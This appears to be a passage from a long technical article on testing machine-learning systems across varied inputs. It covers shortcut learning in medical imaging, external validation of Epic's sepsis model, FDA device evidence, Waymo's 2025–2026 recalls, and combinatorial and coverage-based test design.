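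A separate network trained to identify the hospital was right for 99.95% of NIH images and 99.98% of Mount Sinai images. One clue was a metal token that technicians place in the corner of the image to mark the patient's left or right side. Removing the token would not have hidden the hospital, because on average 36 of the 49 regions in an NIH image were each enough for the network to identify the hospital with at least 95% certainty.

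The study's AUCs for Indiana are imprecise (0.745 to 0.885 for the network trained on both hospitals) because Indiana contributed only 39 images with pneumonia, and the networks trained at a single hospital showed no clear loss there. The software that labelled Mount Sinai's images counted pneumonia as present even when a radiologist had mentioned it only as a possibility, so some of the loss between NIH and Mount Sinai may come from a difference in labelling. The experiment with altered shares is better evidence because it kept the hospitals and their labelling rules fixed.

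### COVID-19 and tests at another hospital

In 2020, several groups reported networks that detected COVID-19 in chest X-rays. Many took all their positive images from one source and all their negative images from another, so any difference between the sources predicted the diagnosis perfectly. In *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020) rebuilt a dataset of this kind, with 408 positive images, most cropped from scientific publications, and 112,120 negative images from NIH. They made a second, more uniform dataset from the Valencia region of Spain, with 1,596 positive images from several hospitals and 96,270 negative images from one. They trained networks on each dataset and tested them on both.

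On held-out images from the dataset used for training, the AUC was above 0.99 in both cases. On the other dataset, it was 0.76 in one case and 0.70 in the other, so the networks lost about half, or a little more, of their advantage over guessing. The same gap appeared with simpler networks and when networks were tested with stricter labels, which counted an image as positive only if a radiologist had seen signs of COVID-19 in it. Taking all the images from one region did not remove the problem.

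DeGrave and colleagues also swapped the left-right markers between a positive and a negative image. By their figures, the network's odds of COVID-19 for the negative image rose from about one in a million to about even. The positive image stayed positive, with lower odds. They compared this with 1,000 swaps of random patches of the same size, and very few had as large an effect. The marker swap used only one pair of images, so it illustrates the shortcut but doesn't measure how often the shortcut decides the network's answer.

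Some shortcuts also work at other hospitals. The networks could recognise a patient's sex and the direction of the X-ray beam just as well on images from elsewhere, and either may correlate with COVID-19 at both hospitals. DeGrave and colleagues conclude that shortcuts may account for part of even the reduced external score, and that testing at a new hospital is not sufficient on its own.

Both studies used DenseNet-121, a network design from 2017, so their exact figures are a poor guide to current products. The mechanism is less likely to have changed, because it comes from the data, and a more capable network is presumably at least as good at detecting a label in the corner of an image.

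### Subgroups that the labels hide

A shortcut may work at every hospital and still fail the patients who most need the system. Doctors treat a collapsed lung (pneumothorax) by inserting a tube into the chest, and Zech and colleagues point out that many of the NIH images labelled "pneumothorax" show such a tube. A network can learn to detect the tube, which is much easier to see than the collapse. It would then do well on treated patients, whose diagnosis is already known, but might miss untreated patients in an emergency department. Testing on images from more hospitals would not reveal this, since tubes are standard treatment everywhere. Because the labels don't record tubes, someone has to mark the tubes in the test images and score the network separately on images with and without them.

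Even when the groups are known, an overall score constrains the score of a small group very little. Walston, Takita and colleagues (2026), in *The current state of demographic subgroup reporting for commercially available AI*, turn the share-times-error formula round to find the worst case. If a system detects a fraction S of all cases, and a subgroup makes up a share x of the patients, the lowest possible detection rate in that subgroup is

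S_min = 1 − (1 − S)/x,

or zero if the formula gives a negative number. In 27 studies of one widely tested product for chest X-rays, the average detection rate was 84% and women made up 47% of patients. The rate for women could therefore be as low as 66%. For a group that makes up 14% of patients, the typical share of Asian patients in their data, it could be zero. These are limits and not findings. They assume that every missed case falls in one group, and that the group's share of the sick matches its share of all patients. Nothing here suggests that the product actually does worse for women, but the overall score cannot rule it out.

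### The Epic sepsis model

Epic Systems, a large American supplier of hospital record software, released a model in 2018 that predicts sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The model used a form of logistic regression, a weighted sum of facts about the patient, rather than deep learning. It is relevant here because hundreds of hospitals adopted it, while Epic's published accuracy figures came from three sites.

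In *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021) tested Epic's sepsis prediction model on 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan. They found an AUC of 0.63, while Epic had reported 0.76 to 0.83. At the alert threshold they studied, the model missed 1,709 of 2,552 patients with sepsis (67%) and raised alerts for 18% of all stays. About 12% of those alerts were correct.

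Much of the gap came from how sepsis was defined and timed, rather than from the change of hospital. In University of Michigan IHPI's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, co-author Karandeep Singh explains that Epic identified sepsis from billing codes and dated its onset from when a clinician acted, for example by ordering antibiotics. The Michigan team used a clinical definition and discarded scores that came after a clinician had intervened. The model also took antibiotic orders as an input. Much like a chest tube, an antibiotic order predicts the recorded diagnosis because a doctor has already suspected it. Singh adds that Epic's analysis was not wrong, and that the two sides differed over definitions.

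*A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* (Patel, Crusco and colleagues, 2026) gives better evidence that a model's performance depends on the hospital. Across three studies with 922,754 patients, the pooled AUC of Epic's first sepsis model was 0.65. One of these studies covered nine hospitals in a single network, where the AUC ranged from 0.54, barely better than guessing, to 0.72.

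Epic released a second version in 2022. It uses boosted decision trees, so it isn't deep learning either, and hospitals can tune it on their own past records. Wong, Currey and colleagues tested it on 227,091 hospital visits in four health systems, all of which had tuned it first (*Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, 2026). The threshold in the table is the score, from 0 to 100, at which the model detects 60% of sepsis cases.

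| Health system | AUC | Threshold for 60% of cases | Share of alerted patients with sepsis |
|---|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan | 0.82 | 14 | 13% |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 0.85 | 29 | 26% |
| Emory Healthcare | 0.90 | 37 | 25% |
| MetroHealth | 0.92 | 35 | 20% |

The new version did better than the old one at every site. No site ran the new version untuned, so it is unknown how much of the improvement came from tuning. The scores leave out patients who developed sepsis in the first hour without a blood count, who made up between 10% and 30% of sepsis cases, depending on the site. On the same visits, the old version's AUC ranged from 0.65 to 0.84, so at its best site it reached the level that Epic had originally reported. The same model could produce either the low score of 2021 or Epic's higher one, depending on the patients and the definition of sepsis. According to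 Epic, more than 100 organisations were still using the old version in August 2025.

### How developers test medical devices now

Several recent surveys of medical AI products give alarming figures, but they mostly count what companies and researchers have published. A figure may be missing from a document because nobody ran the test, or only because nobody wrote down the result.

Windecker, Baj and colleagues (2025), in *Generalizability of FDA-Approved AI-Enabled Medical Devices for Clinical Use*, distinguish most clearly between missing tests and missing reports. They read the public summaries of 903 devices authorised by the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) up to August 2024. Of these summaries, 505 (56%) reported a study of clinical performance, 218 (24%) stated that there had been no such study, and 180 (20%) did not say whether there had been one. Even the 218 devices without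 a clinical study may have had technical tests, and some of the products on the FDA's list are scanners with AI features, for which a study of diagnostic accuracy may not be the obvious test. Most devices reach the American market by a route that requires equivalence to an existing product and does not always require clinical tests.

Information about where the test data came from is scarcer. Lin, Jain and colleagues (2025), in *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices*, examined 691 devices cleared up to July 2023. The summaries included the number of test sites for 127 devices (median four), the sample size for 323 (median 300 patients), and the patients' demographics for only 31. A company that ran a study must know how many hospitals took part, so much of the missing information was probably known but not reported.

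The medians are more concerning, because they describe the devices whose makers did report. If 10% of 300 patients have the disease, the test includes 30 sick patients. By the zero-failure bound given earlier, a device that finds all 30 could still miss almost one case in ten. Four hospitals would contribute seven or eight sick patients each, too few to show whether the device fails at one of them.

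Published studies have a similar pattern. Walston and colleagues found 545 studies that tested commercial radiology products on outside patients, and 83 of them gave separate results by sex, age or ethnicity. Of the 392 studies that reported the make-up of their patients, only 77 also gave separate results. In the other 315, the researchers knew the group sizes and had the product's outputs, so the analysis would have taken little extra work. But it would not always have been informative. In 14 of 21 datasets for tuberculosis detection, the numbers may have been too small to compare men and women reliably.

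The evidence of improvement is mixed. Lin and colleagues found an assessment of demographic bias for 19% of devices cleared since 2021, compared with 2.5% of earlier devices. But Walston and colleagues found no clear rise over time in the share of published studies with subgroup results.

In *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, Abulibdeh, Cajas Ordóñez and colleagues (2026) linked only 34 of the 1,357 devices to registered clinical trials. Nine of those trials reported any subgroup analysis, and three measured outcomes such as death or serious illness. The title does not describe all testing, because the team did not count ordinary accuracy studies. Those are much more common, as the 545 studies in Walston and colleagues' review show. The team also found trials mainly through links in FDA summaries, so they could have missed trials that the summaries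 did not link to. Abulibdeh and colleagues caution that a lack of published evidence does not necessarily mean poor oversight, since the FDA also has information that it does not publish. Hospitals cannot see that information, so unpublished tests are of little use to them when choosing a product.

### Testing at each hospital instead

Instead of collecting an ever-wider test set, every hospital could test the product on its own patients. A hospital only needs to know how well the software works there, and it can estimate the failure rate directly from a random sample of its recent patients. Patel and colleagues recommend such local validation, as do Wong, Currey and colleagues.

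The sepsis thresholds are strong evidence for it. The model needed a threshold of 14 to catch 60% of Michigan's cases, so it would have caught fewer with MetroHealth's threshold of 35. Michigan could not have found the right threshold by testing on other hospitals' patients, however varied they were.

Local validation is much weaker at exposing shortcuts. If a hospital tunes a model on its own records and then tests it on its own patients, the training and test data again come from the same source. At Mount Sinai, a network made no errors on 6,254 test images when distinguishing portable X-rays taken on the wards from those taken in the emergency department. The two departments used scanners from different manufacturers, and one set of images was stored with black and white reversed. Zech and colleagues noticed this only when they looked through the images by hand. Pneumonia was also more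 common on the wards (41% against 33%), so a network that used the make of scanner as a clue would have scored better on a local test.

A local test can still give an accurate average score, because the clue remains valid as long as the scanners stay where they are, and the hospital can repeat the test when it replaces them. But doctors already know which ward a patient is on, so a system that scores higher by identifying the ward doesn't give them any more help with the diagnosis.

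The other difficulty is that a single hospital may have too few cases. For tuberculosis detection, Walston and colleagues estimate that a reliable comparison between the sexes needs about 139 infected patients of each sex. That means testing 2,798 patients in all if 10% are infected, or about 28,000 if 1% are. A large hospital can collect enough cases of a common condition. Michigan, for example, recorded 1,345 sepsis cases in four months. A small hospital may wait years for enough cases of a rarer disease. Many hospitals also do no testing of their own before they start using a sepsis model.

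A model therefore needs both a varied test before release and local validation. The varied test is more likely to reveal shortcuts and weak subgroups, while local validation is used to set the threshold and estimate the failure rate. Hospitals can also combine their local tests. In the 2026 sepsis study, the four health systems ran the same analysis on their own patients and shared the results but no patient records. With enough hospitals, this would produce a very varied test set with a separate score for each source, which avoids the pooling error behind the AUC of 0.931. It would work only if all the hospitals defined the disease in the same way.

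## Rare road situations and the Waymo recalls of 2025 and 2026

Failures after release are also evidence about testing, because the tests before release did not prevent them. In the United States, a manufacturer that finds a safety defect in its vehicles must report it to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road safety regulator, and recall the vehicles. Between December 2025 and November 2026, Waymo, Alphabet's driverless taxi company, filed recalls over five situations that are rare in ordinary driving: stopped school buses, flooded roads, freeway construction zones, closed freeway lanes and police hand signals. Insurance Journal's *Waymo Recalls Thousands of Robotaxis Over Risk of Entering Construction Zones* (2026) also mentions earlier recalls over the movement of a towed vehicle and poles.

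Waymo owns its cars, so it carries out these recalls by installing new software or changing where and when the cars may drive, without sending them to a workshop. Each recall covers most or all of the driverless fleet, from 3,067 cars in the first to 4,488 in the last two, because the cars share their software. The number of cars recalled therefore doesn't show how many drove incorrectly.

### Stopped school buses

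American drivers must stop when a school bus flashes its red lights and swings out a stop sign to show that children are getting on or off. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), Waymo explains why its cars sometimes drove on. The software already had a feature that keeps cars from blocking priority vehicles, including public buses and school buses. A release dated 20 August 2025, which reached most of the fleet in mid-September, changed how the software predicts what other road users will do. With the new predictions, the software sometimes classified a Waymo car waiting for a school bus as blocking it, and the feature then moved the car forward, past the flashing lights. The feature had not caused this behaviour before the release.

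Waymo's monitoring recorded the first known case on 22 September, when a car slowed to five miles an hour and then passed a school bus before the stop arm had retracted. Engineers found the cause in October while investigating a rise in such events. Between 5 and 17 November, Waymo updated the software on all 3,067 cars so that it no longer ranks getting out of the way above staying stopped for the bus. Police and school authorities had issued 12 citations by then, and there were no collisions.

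The number of known cases also depends on where cameras are recording. Phil Koopman, a specialist in the safety of self-driving cars, points out that most reports came from Austin, Texas, where school buses carry enforcement cameras (Koopman, in *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*). In Atlanta, someone had to notice an incident as it happened.

On 12 January 2026, eight weeks after Waymo had finished installing the fix, another of its cars passed a school bus in Austin, for a different reason. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents but does not regulate, gives a preliminary account in *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). The empty Waymo, coming towards the bus, was the first vehicle to stop for it. The software then sent a question to remote assistance, the staff who advise the cars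 from a distance: "is this a school bus with active signals?" A worker in Michigan answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms. Five human drivers also passed the bus, four of them before the Waymo did, and nobody crashed.

A test of the driving software alone could easily miss this failure, because the car had already stopped correctly. To catch it, the test would have to include the remote workers, the pictures they see and the time they have to answer. It is also a weakness that the software needed remote help, since the bus was showing its lights and arms in clear daylight.

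NHTSA opened a recall query, an inquiry into whether a remedy worked, on 6 November 2026. It covers 2,895 cars. According to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026), most of the reported incidents happened after the fix. The rate of violations could still have fallen, because the faulty release was in wide use for about two months before the fix, and nearly a year passed between the fix and the query. But the fix did not make the cars reliable around school buses. Schools in Atlanta recorded six violations, and Austin's school district has documented 19, including one in which a car stopped briefly and then drove on while a student was crossing.

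One type of input can therefore hide several faults. Removing the conflict between the prediction method and the older feature did not address a wrong answer from Michigan, and NHTSA is still looking for the causes of the other late incidents. In its information request to Waymo, NHTSA split the situation into four behaviours: passing a bus that is about to load or unload, is doing so, is finishing, or has its stop arm out for any reason. A test suite with a single "stopped school bus" scenario would nominally cover the type but could still miss three of these behaviours.

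### Flooded roads

On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo came to an impassable flooded stretch of a road with a 40 mph speed limit. The car detected the water and slowed down, but kept going. Waymo restricted its operations the same day and decided on a recall four days later, as it describes in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026). The recall covers 3,791 cars that use the fifth or sixth generation of its driving system.

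The affected versions go back to March 2022, so the problem looks more like a long-standing gap than a fault introduced by one update, although the report does not establish when the behaviour began.

Waymo's first remedy narrowed the operational domain without changing the driving software. It used weather controls and map changes to keep cars away from faster roads at times and places with a high risk of flooding. In its May report, Waymo said it was still developing a final remedy, and NHTSA required an amended report describing one. Narrowing the domain is a sensible response to a type of input a system cannot handle, and here it took less than a day, but its effectiveness depends on how well Waymo can predict where flooding will occur.

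More photographs of floods in the test set would not necessarily have revealed this fault. The system did recognise the floodwater, so a test of recognition alone would have counted the event as a success. The pass criterion has to cover how the car responds to the water.

### Freeway construction zones and closed lanes

Two recalls concern cars that drove into closed parts of a freeway. The table uses Waymo's account in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) for the recall of 3,871 cars, and press reports for the November recall of 4,488 cars.

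| Date in 2026 | Known incidents | Waymo's response |
|---|---|---|
| 11 and 19 April | 6 in Phoenix | Limits on freeway driving, then measures to improve awareness of closures |
| 18 May | 7 cars in the San Francisco Bay Area | Limits on freeway driving, then new software from 16 June |
| 1 October to 6 November | 8 | An update on 6 November to reduce exposure to closed lanes |
| 9 November | 3 cars in coned-off lanes | No freeway driving without a specialist in the car |

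In Phoenix, the cars failed to recognise signs that a ramp was closed and drove past them into planned construction zones. In the Bay Area, they drove between the cones that marked a closed lane. Waymo says that in the Bay Area incidents the software put too much weight on avoiding other freeway hazards "and/or" failed to recognise the construction zone. The first cause is a problem of priorities, as with the school buses, and the second is a problem of perception. Waymo does not say how many of the seven incidents each cause explains.

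The June software addressed both causes and made cars slow down when they might be in a construction zone. Waymo also improved its advance information about planned closures and gave remote workers more ways to help a car that had entered one. Waymo began to resume freeway driving on 25 June.

Five of the six Phoenix incidents happened on one day, and so did all seven in the Bay Area. One human driver may well read a row of cones correctly after another has misread it, but Waymo's cars share their software, so a closure that one car handles incorrectly is likely to cause errors in others. The incidents are therefore closer to one or two independent discoveries than to thirteen, but because of the shared software, a rare weakness can also put several cars among construction workers within hours.

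By October, Waymo's cars were entering closed lanes again. The June software may never have handled these cases, or a later release may have undone part of the repair. *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles* (Wilkins, 2026) reports that the three cars entered the coned-off lanes only days after the update of 6 November. According to *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026), another Waymo tried the next day to overtake police who were slowing all the traffic on a freeway, and it drove briefly onto the shoulder before the police blocked it.

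California's Department of Motor Vehicles then barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways from 11 November, calling them an "imminent hazard to public safety". To return, the company has to show that its cars can handle construction zones, emergency scenes and other complex conditions (Paoletto (2026), in *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*). Waymo soon suspended driverless freeway trips in its other cities. It filed the closed-lane recall on 19 November, when it still had no permanent remedy. It reported no collisions or injuries from the closed-lane incidents.

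### Police hand signals

On the same day, Waymo filed a second recall of 4,488 cars, over intersections where police or other emergency workers direct traffic by hand. Cars with the fault could stop for a signal and then fail to stay stopped. A collision revealed the fault. According to Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026), a Waymo followed an officer's directions, and then something temporarily obstructed the officer. Waymo had finished installing the new software on 6 November, before filing the recall.

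A test set of still images cannot reveal this kind of failure, however many uniforms and gestures it includes. The system may recognise the signal in every image and still fail when a van hides the officer for two seconds. The test input has to be a sequence in which the officer gives the signal and then disappears from view before waving the car on.

### Waymo's crash record

Waymo's overall crash record appears very good. Rivers notes that the company claims 95% fewer serious crashes than human drivers. In December 2025, it claimed twelve times fewer injury crashes involving pedestrians, or about 92% fewer (Bloomberg Government's *Waymo Plans Software Recall to Address Bus Incidents* (2025)).

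Both figures come from Waymo. *Do Autonomous Vehicles Outperform Latest-Generation Human-Driven Vehicles?* (2024), a study of insurance claims by Di Lillo and colleagues, is the closest thing to an outside check. It found that over 25.3 million miles, Waymo's cars had 88% fewer property damage claims and 92% fewer bodily injury claims than human drivers. The study is only partly independent, because Waymo staff wrote it with staff of Swiss Re, a reinsurance company. Claims are still a useful check, since the other party usually makes them. Waymo's cars drove all of those miles before the software releases that led to the school-bus recall.

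Waymo's good crash record is compatible with the recalls, partly because the situations are rare and partly because crash statistics leave out dangerous driving that does not end in a crash. None of the 12 school-bus citations or the closed-lane incidents involved a crash, so none of them affected the crash rate. Even if every Waymo drove past every school bus, the rate would not change until one hit a child. The statistics do include the collision that led to the hand-signal recall and one in January 2026, when a Waymo struck a child near a school in Santa Monica, causing minor injuries. NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2026) lists the Santa Monica collision as a separate investigation.

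A better measure for school buses would be violations per encounter. Koopman estimates that Waymo's record on this measure is perhaps ten times worse than human drivers', though he calls this a back-of-the-envelope figure. Waymo maintained that its cars were better than human drivers around school buses even before the cars improved. Settling the matter would require knowing how many school buses Waymo's cars encountered and how often the same cameras record human drivers passing buses.

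A company can often avoid the situations its cars are known to handle badly and keep most of the fleet's benefit. Waymo did this with floods and freeways. So although having far fewer serious crashes is a reasonable argument for keeping a fleet on the road, it is a weak argument for tolerating a known fault, such as the one near school buses. Koopman reports that Austin's school district asked Waymo to stop driving during school-bus hours and that Waymo refused.

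### What the recall reports leave out

The recall reports describe faults and remedies but not the test suites, so they do not show whether Waymo's tests before the August 2025 release included stopped school buses. The suite may have had none, which would be a plain gap in coverage. It may have included buses that never triggered the older feature, which would mean too little variety among the school bus cases. Or it may have used simulated buses that behaved differently from real ones, which would be a fault in the simulator.

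It is also hard to judge from the reports how well a learned model performs. The school-bus fault involved a rule about priorities, the flood response was a wrong decision after a correct detection, and the January failure in Austin involved an answer from a person. Such cars usually rely on neural networks for perception and prediction, but it is unclear from the reports which components are learned. The recalls are stronger evidence for testing the whole service in varied situations than for adding varied images to a single network's test set.

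Recall counts cannot rank companies fairly, because a company with many cars, good monitoring and a willingness to file reports will have more recalls than one that notices fewer problems.

### Waymo's published testing methods

Waymo has published more about its methods than about its individual tests. Paoletto notes that Waymo runs trials on closed courses and then tests in phases on public roads before it expands its service. *Collision Avoidance Testing of the Waymo Automated Driving System* (2022), by Kusano and colleagues at Waymo, describes one of the company's methods for testing in simulation. The team collects dangerous situations from human crash data, its own test driving and expert knowledge of the operational domain. It recreates them in simulation, partly from sensor data recorded on roads and test tracks. The system has to do well on collisions and serious injuries compared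 with a model of an unimpaired human driver who is always watching the danger.

This method covers emergencies that another road user causes, such as a car that pulls out suddenly. At a flooded road or a closed lane, the danger arises because the Waymo keeps driving, so the method probably wouldn't find most of the faults behind these recalls. Waymo has other tests, which may have covered such situations.

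An earlier Waymo study has a similar bias. In *Waymo Simulated Driving Behavior in Reconstructed Fatal Crashes* (2021), Scanlon and colleagues reconstructed 72 fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona, and replaced one of the drivers with Waymo's software. The software avoided every collision when it replaced the driver who had started the crash, and 82% when it replaced the driver who had to react. These are impressive results on situations in which people die, but past human crashes are a poor source of mistakes that attentive drivers seldom make, such as pulling away from a school bus to get out of its way.

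### Retesting after each software update

Koopman also argues that if the school-bus failures were new in autumn 2025, the safe miles before them came from different software and did not predict how the new version would behave around buses. Waymo confirmed in its report that the failures appeared only with the August release.

An update can cause a failure elsewhere in the system even if it improves the component it changes, because engineers have adjusted the rest of the system to that component's old output, including its errors. Waymo's new prediction method was presumably better on average, or the company would not have released it. But it sent different predictions to a feature that nobody had changed, which altered how the car behaved beside a school bus. Engineers who reran only the prediction tests would have had no reason to notice.

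The safest practice is to rerun every test scenario for each release and compare the old and new versions separately on each type of situation, because an average would hide a change in performance on a rare type.

A few runs of each type of situation are not enough. If a new release starts to fail in 2% of encounters with a stopped school bus, 100 independent simulated encounters have an 87% chance of including at least one failure. With 1,000 types of situation, 100 runs of each come to 100,000 runs per release, which is practical only in simulation. The runs also have to differ in ways that matter, which for the school bus include the direction of approach, the number of lanes and when the stop arm extends.

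Urgent repairs leave the least time to run the full test suite. Waymo decided on the school-bus fix on 30 October 2025 and began to install it six days later, outside its normal release schedule. It reports that the fix passed validation but does not describe the tests. Delay would also have been dangerous, since the cars were still passing stopped school buses. A company can avoid choosing between rushed testing and a dangerous delay by restricting where its cars drive until the full suite has run, though it loses some trips.

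Replaying the recorded failure is the obvious first test of a repair, but passing it is weak evidence that the repair works. Hamlet and Taylor made the same argument about old debugging tests. For a closed freeway lane, a more useful test would be run at night with different cone spacing, no warning sign and a slow lorry in the next lane, in combinations the engineers had not seen when they wrote the fix.

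## Listing the input types that must be tested

A team can find the gaps in a test set only by comparing it with a list of the input types that must be tested. Engineers usually start this list from the written operational domain, for example "city streets, country roads and freeways, by day and night, in all weather". They divide the domain into cells, each of which is one combination of conditions, such as a pedestrian crossing a country road in fog at dusk.

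### From a written domain to cells

The first step is to list the factors, which are the conditions that could affect whether the system fails. Jöckel and colleagues suggest looking for anything that degrades the input, such as rain or a dirty lens. They add that this takes expert knowledge and that teams often don't do it explicitly, so a test set for traffic signs may lack snow-covered signs. Some factors, such as the layout of a railway track, have no obvious values. Wiesbrock (2026), in *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains*, describes a track as a chain of curved pieces, each with a length class, a curvature class and a direction.

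The team then divides each factor into ranges. Wiesbrock's rule is to keep dividing until the failure rate is probably the same throughout each class, though he admits that this is hardly possible to do systematically. The team doesn't know the failure rates before testing, so the first division is a guess. If the failures in a "night" cell all come from unlit roads, the team should split the cell. Finer ranges soon require many more tests, because halving every range of four factors multiplies the number of cells by 16.

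The team removes combinations that cannot occur. In a small example in *An Extensive Empirical Study on Evaluation Metrics for Combinatorial Interaction Testing* (2026), this reduces 36 combinations to 34. The team could be wrong about what can occur, so it should record a reason for each removal and keep any doubtful combinations.

The team next sets a minimum number of independent tests for each cell, using the zero-failure bound given earlier and requiring more where a failure would do more harm. After testing, the team lists every cell below its minimum as a gap. It can fill the gap by testing new inputs or remove the cell's conditions from the operational domain.

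### Covering pairs instead of all combinations

Suppose a pedestrian detector must work in four weather conditions, at three light levels, on three types of road and with pedestrians in three positions. That makes 4 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 108 combinations. Staging all of them on a test track would be slow, so testers often settle for pairwise coverage, in which every pair of values from two different factors occurs together in at least one test. This example has 63 such pairs, and 12 tests can cover them all.

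| | Day | Dusk | Night |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | City street, at the roadside | Country road, crossing | Freeway, behind a stopped car |
| Rain | Country road, behind a stopped car | Freeway, at the roadside | City street, crossing |
| Fog | Freeway, crossing | City street, behind a stopped car | Country road, at the roadside |
| Snow | City street, crossing | Country road, behind a stopped car | Freeway, at the roadside |

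At least 12 combinations are needed, since weather and light alone form 12 pairs. But the other 96 combinations remain untested. A detector could miss every pedestrian who crosses in fog at night and still pass, because the only foggy night in the table has a pedestrian at the roadside.

Higher-order coverage closes some of these gaps. Three-way coverage requires every combination of values from any three factors. The 12 tests contain 48 of the 135 such triples, and covering all of them takes at least 36 tests. Four-way coverage requires testing all 108 combinations.

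Pairwise testing assumes that most faults can be triggered by one condition or a combination of two. This assumption seems safer for hand-written code, where a fault may sit in a branch that checks one or two conditions, than for a neural network. Fog, darkness and distance each reduce contrast in an image, and a network may miss a pedestrian only when all three are present.

Pairwise coverage also reduces the number of set-ups more than the number of tests. A team with 3,240 tests to run could run 270 in each of the 12 pairwise cells or 30 in each of the full 108. Every combination of weather and light gets 270 tests under both plans, but under the full plan those tests also vary in road and position. The full plan is better in a simulator, where a new combination takes almost no effort to set up, while the pairwise plan makes sense on a test track.

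The team has to exclude combinations before it chooses the tests, because deleting a test afterwards can leave permitted pairs untested. For example, the team might decide that pedestrians never cross freeways, which is doubtful, and delete the test with that combination from the table. Four permitted pairs, including fog by day, would then lose their only test.

Wiesbrock rejects combinatorial testing of AI because it ignores how often each combination occurs. This is a good reason to reweight the raw score before quoting it, but a much weaker reason not to use the tests to find faults. His own method assigns a probability to every combination. To keep the work manageable, engineers specify only how common each value is and how the factors depend on one another, and an algorithm calculates the probabilities of the combinations.

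### Pairwise coverage in practice

SMIRK, a simulated emergency-braking system from 2022, is a well-documented early example. Its domain is one rural single-lane road in clear daylight, with a speed limit of 70 km/h and at most one pedestrian, who must be upright. Even for this narrow domain, Borg and colleagues wrote 20 data requirements, such as including every distance from 10 to 100 metres and partly visible pedestrians.

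Tests of the whole system varied six factors: three starting points, three distances, six human figures, three walking speeds, five walking directions and three car speeds. These make 2,430 combinations, which a software tool reduced to 25 scenarios. That is too few for the complete pairwise coverage reported in the paper, because six figures and five directions alone form 30 pairs and each scenario contains only one of them. The published list includes 21 of these pairs. In the nine missing pairs, the figure walks straight towards or away from the car. A short script that counts the pairs would have caught the error.

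SMIRK's list was more useful for breaking down the detector's results. On the internal test data, the detector found 99.9% of pedestrians overall but only 78% of those partly out of view at the edge of the picture. These pedestrians appeared in 778 of the 139,526 images (0.6%) but accounted for 169 of the 191 missed pedestrians (88%). The detector still met the requirement to miss no more than 7% of pedestrians within 50 metres, missing 0.28%. The team found the weakness because it had listed partly visible pedestrians and scored them separately.

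Coverage can also be high because the list of input types is incomplete. Sahu and Carlan (2024), in *Towards Defect-based Testing for Safety-critical ML Components*, examined a network that marks railway track in images. Its test set contained 712 of the 714 possible pairs of labels, or 99.7%. The team chose the labels themselves, and the images showed sunny, rainy and cloudy weather but no fog. When the team added artificial fog to the test images, the score for overlap between the marked and true areas fell from 57.7% to 43.9%. The team also tested a network that recognises stop signs. Its test set had no snow, and adding artificial snow raised the share of missed signs from 3.3% to 32.6%.

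Neither experiment used real fog or snow, so the results show that a missing condition may matter, but not how much. The method also counts a lower score as a sign that the new test data are useful. By that standard, random noise was a better addition than fog, because it cut the railway score to below 5%. A team that follows this method needs a separate check that the new inputs could occur in use.

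### The aircraft collision-avoidance studies

Two 2026 studies from the German Aerospace Center examine test data for neural networks that give pilots instructions for avoiding another aircraft. Under European aviation guidance, such data should be complete and representative.

The August study, *Coverage-Driven Verification for Safety-by-Design in AI-Based Collision Avoidance Systems*, examines one input variable at a time. It uses 1.97 million rows of data from earlier simulations, which the team had not designed for coverage. The team divided the range of each variable into 100 bins (20 for the other aircraft's speed) and calculated three measures. Bin coverage is the share of bins with at least one row of data. The other two compare the share of data in each bin, Q, with a target share, P. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence is

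D = sum over all bins of P × ln(P/Q),

and Cramér's V is

V = √(sum over all bins of (Q − P)²/P).

KL divergence and V are both zero for a perfect match. The team rated a KL divergence below 0.05 or a V below 0.1 as excellent, and a KL divergence of at least 0.5 or a V of at least 0.4 as a fail.

| Variable | Target | Bins with data | KL divergence | Cramér's V |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Vertical system* | | | | |
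| Relative altitude | Normal | 89.65% | 1.0382 (fail) | 0.1682 (good) |
| Own vertical speed | Normal | 64.35% | 1.5507 (fail) | 0.2357 (moderate) |
| Time to closest approach | Uniform | 100% | 0.0002 (excellent) | 0.0013 (excellent) |
| *Horizontal system* | | | | |
| Distance | Uniform | 100% | 0.0236 (excellent) | 0.0212 (excellent) |
| Bearing | Uniform | 99.41% | 1.1164 (fail) | 0.2782 (moderate) |
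| Relative heading | Uniform | 95.29% | 1.1599 (fail) | 0.5563 (fail) |
| Other aircraft's speed | Uniform | 100% | 0.0444 (excellent) | 0.0202 (excellent) |
| Time to closest approach | Uniform | 100% | 0.0019 (excellent) | 0.0060 (excellent) |

The team had also tried a chi-squared significance test, but the data had so many rows that the test rejected even the vertical system's time to closest approach, which matches its target almost perfectly.

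Bin coverage differs from the other measures because it ignores proportions. Relative altitude has data in nearly 90% of its bins, but most of the data lie within 500 feet of zero, while the target spreads across 2,800 feet in each direction. Part of that mismatch may come from the target itself, because the team assumed a broad normal curve and acknowledges that real encounters concentrate near small altitude differences.

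The KL divergence is much more sensitive to empty bins than V. Suppose the target is uniform, seven of 100 bins are empty, and the data are spread evenly across the rest. An empty bin would make the KL divergence infinite, so the team gave each empty bin a share of one in a million. The KL divergence is then 0.58, which is a fail, and V is 0.27, which is moderate. A share of one in a billion would raise the KL divergence to 1.06 for the same data.

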